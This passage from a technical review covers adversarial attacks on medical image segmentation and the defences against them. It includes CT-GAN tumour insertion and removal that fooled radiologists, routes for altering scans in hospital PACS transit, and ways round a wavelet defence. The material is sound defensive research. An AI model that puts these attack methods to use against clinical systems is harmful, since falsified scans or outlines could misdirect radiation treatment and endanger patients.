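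The program starts from random control points and takes one gradient step to increase the difference between the U-Net's outputs on the shaded and original scans. It then updates the U-Net's weights to reduce that difference. Like the CT attack, the method uses the network's own output as the reference, so it also works on scans without expert outlines.

The task was to outline the muscle of the left ventricle when very few patients had expert outlines. These are the mean Dice scores on 20 test patients:

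| Training scans | Method | 1 outlined patient | 3 outlined patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlined only | Ordinary random changes | 0.560 | 0.796 |
| Outlined only | Adversarial pixel noise added | 0.570 | 0.811 |
| Outlined only | Adversarial shading added | 0.650 | 0.826 |
| With unlabelled scans | Adversarial pixel noise | 0.625 | 0.826 |
| With unlabelled scans | Adversarial shading | 0.692 | 0.830 |
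| With unlabelled scans | Trained generators | 0.710 | 0.823 |

The last row comes from Chaitanya and colleagues, whose generators learn to make images that improve the segmentation network. These generators did about as well as the 16 control points. Chaitanya and colleagues also found that generators trained only to fool a discriminator tended to leave the image unchanged, which makes sense because an unaltered scan already looks real. The training objective therefore also has to reward changes, for example by rewarding errors.

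In another experiment, Chen, Qin and colleagues trained on scans of 14 people with healthy hearts and tested on scans of 4 healthy people and 80 patients with heart disease. Adversarial shading raised the mean Dice score from 0.841 to 0.868. The score for healthy hearts hardly changed (0.911 to 0.912), while the score for enlarged, weakened hearts rose from 0.831 to 0.871 and the score for hearts after a heart attack rose from 0.805 to 0.847. This is good evidence that the method helps with unfamiliar patients, but weaker evidence that it helps with unfamiliar hospitals, because all the scans came from one dataset.

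Random shading, trained with the same loss, reached 0.852, a gain of 0.011, and the adversarial search added another 0.016. Part of the improvement came from the loss, which compares the edges of the two outlines as well as the pixel probabilities. Without the edge term, adversarial shading reached only 0.859. Adversarial noise with the full loss reached 0.856, about 0.012 below adversarial shading with the same loss.

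Chen, Qin and colleagues ran every scan through N4, a program that removes bias fields, before training and testing. The gains therefore came on scans with little shading left, so the experiment doesn't show that the U-Net learned to cope with shading. The U-Net may have improved because it relied less on exact brightness and more on shape. The paper's tables give no Dice scores for attacked scans.

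### AdvChain's two steps

In 2022 the same group extended the method to four kinds of change and called it AdvChain. It adds pixel noise, smooth deformation and affine changes, which shift, rotate or rescale the whole image. For each scan, AdvChain includes each kind with a probability of one half and applies the chosen ones in random order. Training then alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the network's weights fixed. Start from random settings $t$, measure the disagreement $R$ between the outputs on the original and changed scans, and move the settings in the direction that raises it:

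$$t \leftarrow \Pi\left(t + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_t R}{\|\nabla_t R\|_2}\right)$$

2. Hold the settings fixed. Update the weights to lower $R$ and, where expert outlines exist, the usual segmentation error.

Here $\Pi$ returns the settings to their allowed range, such as a rotation of at most 30 degrees. AdvChain takes only one search step per scan. All four changes are differentiable formulas, so gradients pass through them to the settings, and the program needs no second network.

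### Why an invertible warp helps

The CT attack's loss rose even when the U-Net correctly followed an organ to a new place. AdvChain avoids this by moving the new output back before comparing:

$$R = \text{distance}\Big(f(x),\;T_t^{-1}\big(f(T_t(x))\big)\Big)$$

For the 20-pixel-wide organ that moved 2 pixels, a perfect network's two outlines had a Dice score of only 0.90. Once the program shifts the second outline back, they match exactly and $R$ is zero. Moving the organ therefore doesn't raise $R$, and the search can raise it only by making the network less consistent.

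This works only if the program can undo the warp. Suppose two pixels in the new image both copy location 12 of the old one, and no pixel copies location 11. Then the tissue at location 11 is missing from the new image, and no reverse warp can recover its label.

AdvChain prevents such losses by treating the deformation as a flow. A smooth velocity field gives every point a direction and speed, and the program moves each point along the flow for one unit of time. Paths in a smooth flow can't cross, so tissue never folds over itself or vanishes, and reversing the velocities returns each point to its start. Mathematicians call a smooth warp with a smooth inverse diffeomorphic.

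Instead of inverting the warp, a program can apply it to the original output and compare the result with the network's output for the altered image. But if the warp has folded or torn the anatomy, the warped labels may not describe anything real.

### Results on hearts and prostates

AdvChain's developers tested it on MRI scans of the heart and prostate, again with a U-Net. The next table compares random settings with searched ones, using three outlined patients plus 25 unlabelled ones for the heart and 11 for the prostate. The values are mean Dice scores:

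| Change used in training | Heart, random | Heart, searched | Prostate, random | Prostate, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | 0.771 | 0.786 | 0.588 | 0.621 |
| Shading | 0.786 | 0.796 | 0.609 | 0.612 |
| Affine | 0.770 | 0.789 | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| Deformation | 0.784 | 0.801 | 0.610 | 0.641 |
| Chain of several | 0.780 | 0.808 | 0.627 | 0.649 |

Searching helped in all ten comparisons. Deformation was the most useful single change to train on for both organs, although shading hurt segmentation more than deformation did for three of the four organs in the CT attack. The change that hurts a network most may not be the best one to train on, though the two experiments differ in too many ways to settle this.

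AdvChain's search for the worst chain settings accounts for only part of its benefit. Before AdvChain training, the U-Net scored 0.749 on hearts and 0.549 on prostates. Training on random chains raised these scores by 0.032 and 0.078, and the search added another 0.028 and 0.022. The prostate test set had only six patients, so the 0.022 gain might not appear in a larger one.

With outlines for only one heart patient, AdvChain raised the mean Dice score from 0.388 to 0.586, while the best competing method reached 0.539. Its advantage over standard training shrank as outlines for more patients were added, so a commercial product trained on hundreds of outlined scans would probably gain much less.

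All these scores come from unaltered scans in the same datasets as the training scans. They show better accuracy on such scans when labels are scarce, but they don't measure how a U-Net trained with AdvChain would perform under attack or on scans from another hospital.

### The case for and against generators

AdvChain gives several reasons for avoiding generators. Generators are large networks that need many training images, and training them against a discriminator is unstable and takes a lot of computation. Optimising a random chain of changes would mean stacking several generators, which would take a lot of memory. A generator that outputs displacements directly may also produce a deformation that the program can't invert.

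*Enabling Data Diversity* (Gao, Tang and colleagues, 2021) provides opposing evidence. It trains three generators, for affine changes, deformation and brightness, alongside the segmentation network. One backward pass computes the gradients of the network's error with respect to the network's weights and the generated change. The network uses its gradient to lower the error. The program reverses the sign of the other gradient before it reaches the generator, so the generator learns to raise the error. A discriminator and penalties on large changes keep the images plausible.

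The method's deformation penalty compares neighbouring displacements, so it discourages rough fields, unlike the penalty in the CT attack. It makes folds less likely but doesn't rule them out. The method applies the same deformation to the scan and its expert outline, so training doesn't need the deformation's inverse.

Gao and colleagues tested this on CT scans of the head and neck, with 38 scans for training and 10 for testing. The network outlined nine organs at risk:

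| Training changes | Mean Dice |
|---|---|
| Random cropping only | 0.784 |
| Standard hand-designed set | 0.786 |
| The same set without gamma (contrast) changes | 0.798 |
| Earlier generator method, extended to 3D | 0.803 |
| Affine generator | 0.809 |
| Deformation generator | 0.808 |
| Brightness generator | 0.792 |
| All three generators | 0.814 |

The earlier generator method comes from Chaitanya and colleagues. The three generators together beat the better hand-designed set by 0.016, a modest gain on ten scans, and Gao and colleagues report no spread. They also didn't test random changes of the same size as the generated ones, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the search and how much from a better range of changes.

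The objection that generators require too much computation looks overstated for small images. When Gao and colleagues trained a skin lesion classifier, using all three generators increased the training time from 3 hours to 6.2 hours, while the method of Chaitanya and colleagues took 18.7 hours. They don't report times for the 3D scans, where generators would need much more memory, or how often training fails. AdvChain's developers didn't run the generator methods because they considered methods that train extra networks not directly comparable. The disagreement over stability therefore rests mostly on general experience with adversarial networks.

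AdvChain has a clearer advantage with very few scans because it has far fewer numbers to learn. But generators can also work with few outlines if unlabelled scans are available, as the score of 0.710 with one outlined heart patient suggests.

Gao and colleagues state that they aim to improve performance on clean data instead of adversarial samples. They give each kind of generated image its own batch normalisation layers, which rescale features to a standard mean and spread. After training, they use only the layers fitted to clean images. This keeps the generated images from disturbing the network's behaviour on ordinary scans. However, an attacked scan would also pass through the clean layers, which might reduce the resistance gained in training.

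### Retraining on pixel-wise attacks

Other groups have tested retrained segmentation networks under attack, but with pixel-wise methods. In *Adversarial Attack Driven Data Augmentation for Accurate and Robust Medical Image Segmentation*, Pervin, Tao and colleagues (2021) retrained a U-Net on FGSM images made from 1,285 CT images of colon cancer. They also tried an "inverse" FGSM, which moves each pixel in the direction that should lower the error. On clean scans, the IoU rose from 0.81 to 0.84 with FGSM images and to 0.90 with inverse ones. Under the most damaging FGSM setting, retraining raised the IoU from 0.60 to 0.77.

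These results deserve caution. The original U-Net's IoU stayed near 0.50 for 20 passes through the data and then jumped to 0.81 by the thirtieth, so it may not have finished training. Inverse FGSM should help a network, but when Pervin and colleagues applied it to the original U-Net, the IoU fell as low as 0.55. The steps may have been too large for the gradient to be a useful guide. They also didn't try a multi-step attack such as PGD, which would have been a harder test.

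### A wavelet defence

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-wise Noise Guided Selective Wavelet Reconstruction for Robust Medical Image Segmentation*, built a defence into the network itself. It splits an image into a coarse version and three sets of fine detail: horizontal, vertical and diagonal. For a 2×2 block with brightness values $a, b$ in the top row and $c, d$ in the bottom row, the coarse and diagonal parts are

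$$\text{coarse} = \frac{a+b+c+d}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{diagonal} = \frac{a-b-c+d}{2}$$

The network keeps the coarse part, learns how much horizontal and vertical detail to keep, discards the diagonal detail and rebuilds the image. A tiny checkerboard pattern affects only the diagonal part, so this step removes it. The defence is incomplete, though, because the network also receives features from the unfiltered image. Lu and colleagues also add small random noise inside the network's layers during training.

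They tested the defence with PGD under both L-infinity and L2 limits, and with SSAH, an attack that concentrates its changes in fine detail. These are the Dice scores for lung nodules in CT, in percent:

| Network | Clean | PGD, L-infinity | PGD, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 86.7 | 37.6 | 76.9 |
| U-Net, adversarial training | not reported | 76.3 | 83.7 |
| Wavelet network | 87.3 | 69.5 | 82.2 |
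| Wavelet network, adversarial training | not reported | 87.1 | 87.2 |

Adversarial training alone improved the U-Net's robustness more than the wavelet design did, and combining the two worked best. Lu and colleagues say the combination doesn't reduce accuracy on clean images, but their table of adversarially trained networks includes no scores for clean images.

On thyroid ultrasound, the wavelet step contributed the least to the method's robustness. The full design raised the Dice score under L-infinity PGD from 40.6% to 65.4%. Of this 24.8-point gain, the training noise supplied 12.6 points, a block that combines features at several scales 9.6 and the wavelet step 2.6.

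The score of 87.1% under attack is almost the same as the wavelet network's clean score before adversarial training. When a white-box attack does almost no damage, the defence may be excellent, or the attack may have failed to find damaging changes that exist. Halmosi and colleagues' street-scene network also looked robust until they tried other attacks. Lu and colleagues describe their PGD settings only as standard and report no attack designed specifically to defeat the defence. PGD can adapt to some extent if it uses the defended network's gradients. SSAH is a less demanding test because it puts its changes in the fine detail that the wavelet step can suppress.

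An attacker who knew the design could alter the coarse part instead. A shadow that darkens all four pixels of a block by 0.1 changes the coarse value by 0.2 and leaves the fine detail unchanged, so the wavelet step does not remove it. A natural next test would therefore use smooth shadows, which a generator like the one in the CT attack can produce.

### RobustMedSAM and ordinary degradation

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RobustMedSAM*, addressed poor image quality instead of attacks. They joined the image encoder of MedSAM, which was trained on medical images, to the mask decoder of RobustSAM, a version of SAM trained on degraded photographs. They then retrained the decoder on pairs of clean and degraded medical images, using 12 kinds of degradation that include blur, motion artefacts and several types of noise.

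With three points as the prompt, RobustMedSAM had a mean Dice score of 0.719 on degraded images, SAM 0.613 and RobustSAM 0.632. MedSAM scored only 0.201, mostly because its developers trained it with boxes. With boxes, RobustMedSAM scored almost the same as MedSAM (0.804 against 0.801). Six datasets left out of training are the best test here of accuracy on scans from other sources. On these, RobustMedSAM scored only slightly higher than SAM (0.493 against 0.455), with by far the largest gain on dental images.

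RobustMedSAM scored 0.719 on degraded images but only 0.620 on clean ones, which is odd because degradation shouldn't make anatomy easier to outline. During training, the segmentation loss applied only to the degraded image in each pair, so the decoder may have become specialised in degraded images. Li and colleagues describe clean accuracy as preserved because it matches SAM's 0.621, but a hospital would still have reason to worry about a network that does worse on good scans. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that a version of MedSAM trained on the same degradations would have been a fairer comparison.

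These tests didn't include attacks, so they can't show whether RobustMedSAM resists them. Its design may even help an attacker. Xia and colleagues attacked fine-tuned versions of SAM through the public encoder and had to allow for unknown changes to its weights. An attacker wouldn't have to do this with RobustMedSAM, because it keeps MedSAM's public encoder unchanged.

### The missing test against generated attacks

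Neither Lu and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report a test against generated attacks. Gao and colleagues come closest, since they train with generators that learn to raise the segmentation error, but they don't attack the finished network with a new generator.

The evidence from other tasks isn't encouraging. Training on generated nodules gave Liu and colleagues' nodule classifier little protection from pixel noise, and Pal and colleagues' adversarially trained chest X-ray classifier performed close to chance under their diffusion attack. Segmentation networks may behave differently, because every pixel provides a training signal.

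A direct test of the 2019 proposal would be fairly simple. Researchers could retrain the abdominal U-Net on generated slices, with the expert outlines warped to match, and then train a new generator against the retrained U-Net. To measure how much the generator contributes, they could retrain a second U-Net on random deformations and shadows of the same size. Dice scores for both networks on clean scans, scans from another hospital, new generated attacks and PGD attacks would show which kinds of accuracy improved and which got worse.

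## Human readers, hospital systems and safety rules

The experiments so far measure how an altered image affects a network. In a hospital, an attacker must also get that image into the computer systems, and the staff then have two chances to notice a problem. A radiologist may see that the scan looks false, and whoever reviews the outline may see that it doesn't fit the anatomy. One check can catch what the other misses. For example, a scan can look genuine while the liver outline plainly covers the stomach.

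### Six attacks that viewers noticed

Attacks without a tight limit on pixel changes rely on their images looking natural, which only human viewers can judge. *SCOOTER* tested six such attacks on a classifier of everyday photographs, three that change colours and three that use diffusion models. Each of 346 online participants rated 50 real photographs and 50 photographs altered by one of the attacks, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

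| Attack | Share of photographs that fooled the classifier | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv (colour) | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv (colour) | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool (colour) | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP (diffusion) | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA (diffusion) | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

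Many studies look for a significant difference between real and altered images and, if they find none, conclude that viewers can't tell them apart. But a small enough study will find no difference even when the changes are easy to see. *SCOOTER* instead passes an attack only if the ratings of real and altered images are shown to differ by less than 0.2 points. All six attacks failed this test, and the smallest gap was 1.1 points. The attack that viewers found hardest to spot also fooled the classifier least often.

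Automatic realism scores ranked the attacks very differently from human viewers. By Fréchet distance, Natural Color Fool was closest to the real photographs and AdvPP was furthest away, while viewers thought the reverse. Pal and colleagues reported a closely related measure, the FID score, for their attacked chest X-rays, so a good FID score is weak evidence that those X-rays looked realistic.

The study does not show that radiologists would notice an attacked CT scan. Its participants knew that some photographs were altered, and their only task was to find them. The classifier had also been adversarially trained, so the attacks probably had to change the images more than they would to fool an ordinary U-Net. A slightly bent pancreas is also much harder to recognise as wrong than a lizard of the wrong colour, because most people know what colour a lizard should be.

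### Tumours that radiologists believed

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) set out to fool radiologists. They trained two generators on small cubes of lung tissue with the centre blanked out. One learned to fill the gap with a nodule 10 to 16 mm across, and the other with tissue containing at most a tiny, harmless nodule. To tamper with a scan, their program cuts out a cube, redraws its centre with one of the generators, adds noise to match the rest of the scan and pastes the cube back.

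Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience then read 80 complete lung scans without knowing that anyone had tampered with them. Thirty had tumours added, thirty had tumours removed and twenty were untouched. The radiologists reported cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added tumours, and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of scans with tumours removed. Only one radiologist mentioned anything odd, some noise where a tumour had been.

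Mirsky and colleagues then explained the attack and asked the radiologists to find the tampering in 20 more scans. Added tumours still deceived them 70% of the time and removed tumours 90% of the time, according to the results section (the introduction gives 60% and 87%). The warning helped more with added tumours, partly because one radiologist identified several of them from a pattern. Removed tumours leave much less to look at, and the radiologists recognised only 2 of 30 removals and suspected a removal at 5 of 23 places where nothing had been removed.

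An award-winning cancer detection network found cancer in all 30 scans to which Mirsky and colleagues had added tumours. They write that their attack completely fooled the network, but their table shows that the network still found cancer in 4 of the 30 patients whose tumours they had removed from the scans.

The network was in a sense right about the tumours CT-GAN added, because the images did show them. In the attack on abdominal CT, by contrast, the anatomy remains visible and the U-Net outlines it wrongly. A more robust segmentation network would not defend against CT-GAN, because it would outline the false tumour accurately. The outline would pass review, and the patient might receive radiation for a tumour that doesn't exist. Preventing this requires a way to prove that the scan is the one the scanner took.

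### Synthetic X-rays in 2026

People can now make fake scans without training a generator themselves. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a study in which 17 radiologists from six countries looked at 264 X-rays, half of them real and half generated by either ChatGPT or RoentGen, a diffusion model for chest X-rays. The radiologists first rated the technical quality of the ChatGPT images without knowing the study's purpose. When the researchers then asked if they had noticed anything unusual, only 41% had spotted the synthetic images. Once the radiologists knew that some X-rays were synthetic, they classified 75% correctly on average. Individual scores for the ChatGPT images ranged from 58% to 92% and did not correlate with years of experience.

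Generated attacks, such as the one on abdominal CT, usually start from the patient's own scan, which may make them harder for radiologists to recognise than images made from scratch. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, made X-rays showing one of four diseases from a text description, either alone or combined with a healthy person's X-ray. Four radiologists judged each image on its own. They recognised 56.1% of the synthetic images made from text alone but only 34.0% of those built on a real X-ray, and wrongly called 7.6% of real X-rays synthetic. They also disagreed a lot about the images built on real X-rays, so a second reader wouldn't have been a dependable check.

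Readers did no better than guessing with bone scans, which show far less detail than X-rays. In *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images*, four readers had an average accuracy of 48% to 49%.

Radiologists don't normally look for forgeries, so the readings without a warning are the best guide to everyday practice. They suggest that a well-made false scan would usually go unnoticed. But all these images only had to look real, while an attack must also make a network fail. The *SCOOTER* ratings suggest that this second requirement can make images look less realistic. The clinician who assessed Pal and colleagues' attacked X-rays judged whether the diagnosis had changed, not whether the image looked tampered with. It is still unknown how often radiologists would notice an attack on an organ segmentation network.

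### How much of a wrong outline reviewers correct

If an attacked scan looks normal and the network draws a wrong outline on it, the next safeguard is the person who reviews the outline. In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) measured how well this review works when the error comes from ordinary software.

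Guberina and colleagues studied bladder cancer, where the target moves and changes shape from day to day. At each treatment session, software transfers the target outline from an earlier scan to a new one, and a physician corrects it. The researchers picked 13 stretches of outline where two algorithms disagreed by more than 5 mm and where a nearby landmark, such as the edge of a bone, showed the correct position. Thirteen physicians then corrected the same outlines in three sessions, each time starting from a different algorithm's version without knowing which algorithm had produced it.

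If the physicians had worked only from the scan, the starting outline wouldn't have mattered. In fact, the outline that started out worse also ended up worse in 151 of 169 comparisons. On average, the distance $d$ from the correct position followed

$$d_{\text{after}} \approx 0.70\; d_{\text{before}}$$

so an outline that was 10 mm off was still about 7 mm off after review. The best physician left 43% of the error, and at least one physician corrected practically none of it. More than two years of contouring experience improved the result by about 12 to 13 percentage points.

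The test was deliberately hard, because a bladder target includes tissue that may contain invisible tumour cells, so its edge doesn't always follow a border visible on the scan. Reviewers would probably do better with a kidney. The study also comes from a single hospital, and programs that align two scans produced the outlines, with AI used only for the neighbouring organs. Still, every physician saw every case in several versions, so the starting outline is the most likely cause of the difference.

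Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, found a similar effect with commercial software built on U-Nets. Two oncologists, each with more than ten years of experience, outlined the prostate by hand and later edited the software's outline of the same patients. These are the Dice scores against outlines that a panel of three experts agreed on, averaged over 25 patients:

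| Prostate outline | First oncologist | Second oncologist |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Software, edited by the oncologist | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Drawn by hand | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Both oncologists improved the software's outline by editing it, but the outlines they had drawn by hand were better. For the bladder and the heads of the thigh bones, which have clear edges, the edited outlines were about as good as the manual ones or slightly better.

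The software also made the two oncologists agree more, raising the Dice score between their prostate outlines from 0.78 by hand to 0.89. A hospital that measured quality by agreement between staff would have recorded a clear improvement even though the outlines became less accurate. An attacked outline could mislead two reviewers in the same way.

Researchers call this tendency automation bias. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026) describes it as especially relevant to contouring because the outlines look complete and plausible when the physician first sees them. Arjmandi and colleagues suggest instead that busy oncologists may knowingly accept an outline they consider good enough, though the error stays in the plan under either explanation.

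Wrong suggestions can also mislead experts in tasks that don't involve editing an outline. *Augmentation or erosion* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. When its suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The system was simulated and gave wrong advice on 12 of its last 40 cases, so these figures don't apply directly to hospitals.

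Who does the checking also matters. Nealon, Douglas and colleagues, in *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, tested an automated planning process for errors at the points where staff had to step in. Staff caught none of the errors at the step where they upload and approve the contours. These staff had no training in checking contours, and Nealon and colleagues conclude that a radiation oncologist must review the final outlines. A physicist also reviews the finished plan, and *Development and validation of a checklist* cites evidence that this is the planning step most likely to detect errors. However, a plan can deliver the intended dose to an outline that is in the wrong place.

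*Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* suggests pointing reviewers to regions where the network's confidence is low. That should help with many ordinary mistakes but is less likely to help against an attack. Most of these attacks raise the cross-entropy, which often makes the network very confident in the wrong label. A confidence map would then mark the error as safe.

A smooth outline that is 8 mm off in one place is a much bigger concern than a ruined liver outline, because reviewers tend to correct only part of the smaller error. Targeted attacks come closest to producing this kind of error because they can force an outline with a realistic shape.

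### From the outline to the dose

An error in an outline harms the patient only if it changes where the radiation goes. The safety margin that planners add around the target absorbs small errors. Guberina and colleagues calculated the dose to the pieces of true target that the worse algorithm had left out. With a 3 mm margin, 38% of these pieces received an effective dose below 95% of the intended level. After the physicians' corrections were combined into one consensus outline, the share was 23% with the same margin, 15% with a 5 mm margin and 8% with a 7 mm margin. There were only 13 test segments, so each of these differences may amount to one or two pieces.

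The pieces were also small, typically 1.4% of the target's volume. Guberina and colleagues add that random errors partly cancel out over many sessions, since a spot missed one day may receive its full dose the next. But an attack could push the outline in the same direction every time. Conventional radiotherapy usually uses one planning scan for the whole course of treatment, so a single bad outline could affect every session.

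Arjmandi and colleagues also calculated doses, with a prescription of 70 gray. They first took plans made for the expert panel's outlines and measured the dose inside the oncologists' outlines plus a margin. For the first oncologist, the dose covering 95% of this volume fell from 70 gray to 59 with the edited software outlines and to 46 with the manual ones, even though the manual outlines were more accurate. The edited outlines were often too small in the middle of the prostate, so more of their volume lay within the high-dose region. With a new plan for each set of outlines, the differences in target dose disappeared.

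That second result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the new plans appear to have been scored against the outlines they were made for, and a plan can cover a wrong outline very well. The patient is in danger when planners aim at a wrong outline that leaves out part of the real prostate. Measuring this danger would require making a plan for the edited outline and then calculating the dose it delivers to the expert panel's outline. Guberina and colleagues' calculation comes much closer to this, so it is the better guide to the risk.

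### Where someone could change a scan

A CT scan travels from the scanner to a central archive, called a PACS, and from there to viewing stations, contouring software and the planning system. Someone could alter it in storage, in transit or on any of the computers that process it. Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 medical image servers and 842 PACS servers exposed to the internet in 2019. They also report that hospitals don't commonly encrypt scans sent within their own networks, partly because older equipment can't handle encryption. In a covert security test at a working hospital, they intercepted and altered CT scans. The server counts are seven years old and don't measure how well each server was protected, but the hospital test shows that altering scans in transit was practical in at least one place.

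An attacker could also interfere before the image exists. An MRI scanner records raw signals, and software turns these into an image, increasingly using neural networks. In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) made tiny changes to the raw data of knee and brain scans so that two such networks drew a short white line that wasn't in the original. Simple reconstructions of the original and changed data looked practically identical, with a structural similarity of about 1.00. Standard measures of image quality couldn't reliably separate the false images from the true ones. The attack produced only a line, not a convincing tumour, and it targets the reconstruction network rather than the segmentation network. But any false detail it creates would reach both the radiologist and the contouring software.

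The radiologists' study that RSNA describes recommends attaching a cryptographic signature when the scanner captures an image, so that later changes can be detected. Checking the signature in the contouring software would expose tampering in the archive or on the network, but not changes made before signing or inside the software itself.

To attack a segmentation network, an attacker needs access to the scan and either the network's weights, a similar public model or many chances to query the network, as in the thyroid ultrasound attack. Images made to fool another network may also work, but they seldom produce the outline the attacker wants.

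### Simpler ways to do harm

Anyone who can rewrite scans inside a hospital can probably do more harm with less effort than by attacking the segmentation network. The outlines and treatment plans are files too, and an attacker can change an outline directly without using a neural network. A ransomware attack harms many patients at once and brings in money. An attacker who still wanted to change images could add or remove a tumour, as Mirsky and colleagues did, and deceive the radiologist as well as the software.

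The counterargument is that an altered scan leaves the records looking normal. An outline changed after approval no longer matches the version the oncologist signed, whereas an altered scan causes the hospital's own software to draw the wrong outline, which the oncologist then signs. Anyone who investigated later would probably blame an ordinary software mistake. That would be a reasonable guess, since nearly a fifth of the AI contour sets in Inverarity and colleagues' hospital data needed moderate or major edits.

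The first argument seems stronger for radiotherapy, because a person reviews the outline and an attacker has easier options. The second is stronger where software measures tumours and nobody checks each outline. Mirsky and colleagues list sabotaging and falsifying research among the possible motives for tampering, and a drug trial that relies on automatic tumour volumes could be a target. These scenarios remain hypothetical. Researchers carried out the hospital test, and neither it nor the reader studies document a real attack on a contouring product in clinical use. Hospitals might not recognise such an attack, because it would look so much like an everyday error.

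### What the rules ask of makers and hospitals

Mercolli and colleagues think testing networks on adversarial images is worthwhile even where nobody would attack, because the images show how a network behaves in the worst case. They want vendors to document their robustness tests together with a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Without one, a claim that a product is robust has no clear meaning. Hospitals would then map each step of their process, estimate how likely each step is to fail and how serious the result would be, and put their checks where the risk is highest. Radiotherapy departments already use this method for complex equipment.

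Article 15 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and lists adversarial examples among the attacks that makers must guard against where appropriate. Article 14, on human oversight, requires makers to help users stay aware of automation bias. Contouring software generally counts as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which should include medical devices.

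In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that lists model evasion, in which someone alters inputs to make a model err, among the threats makers should consider. In separate cybersecurity guidance, the agency asks makers for a threat model and security testing of the device. Such guidance is not binding, but makers have a strong incentive to follow it when they apply for approval.

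Neither the European articles nor the American guidance sets a minimum Dice score under attack or prescribes which attacks to run, so makers can largely choose their own tests. Wang and Xu's MRI experiment showed that results can depend heavily on the attack's loss function, so a maker could report a score that overstates its network's robustness without intending to mislead.
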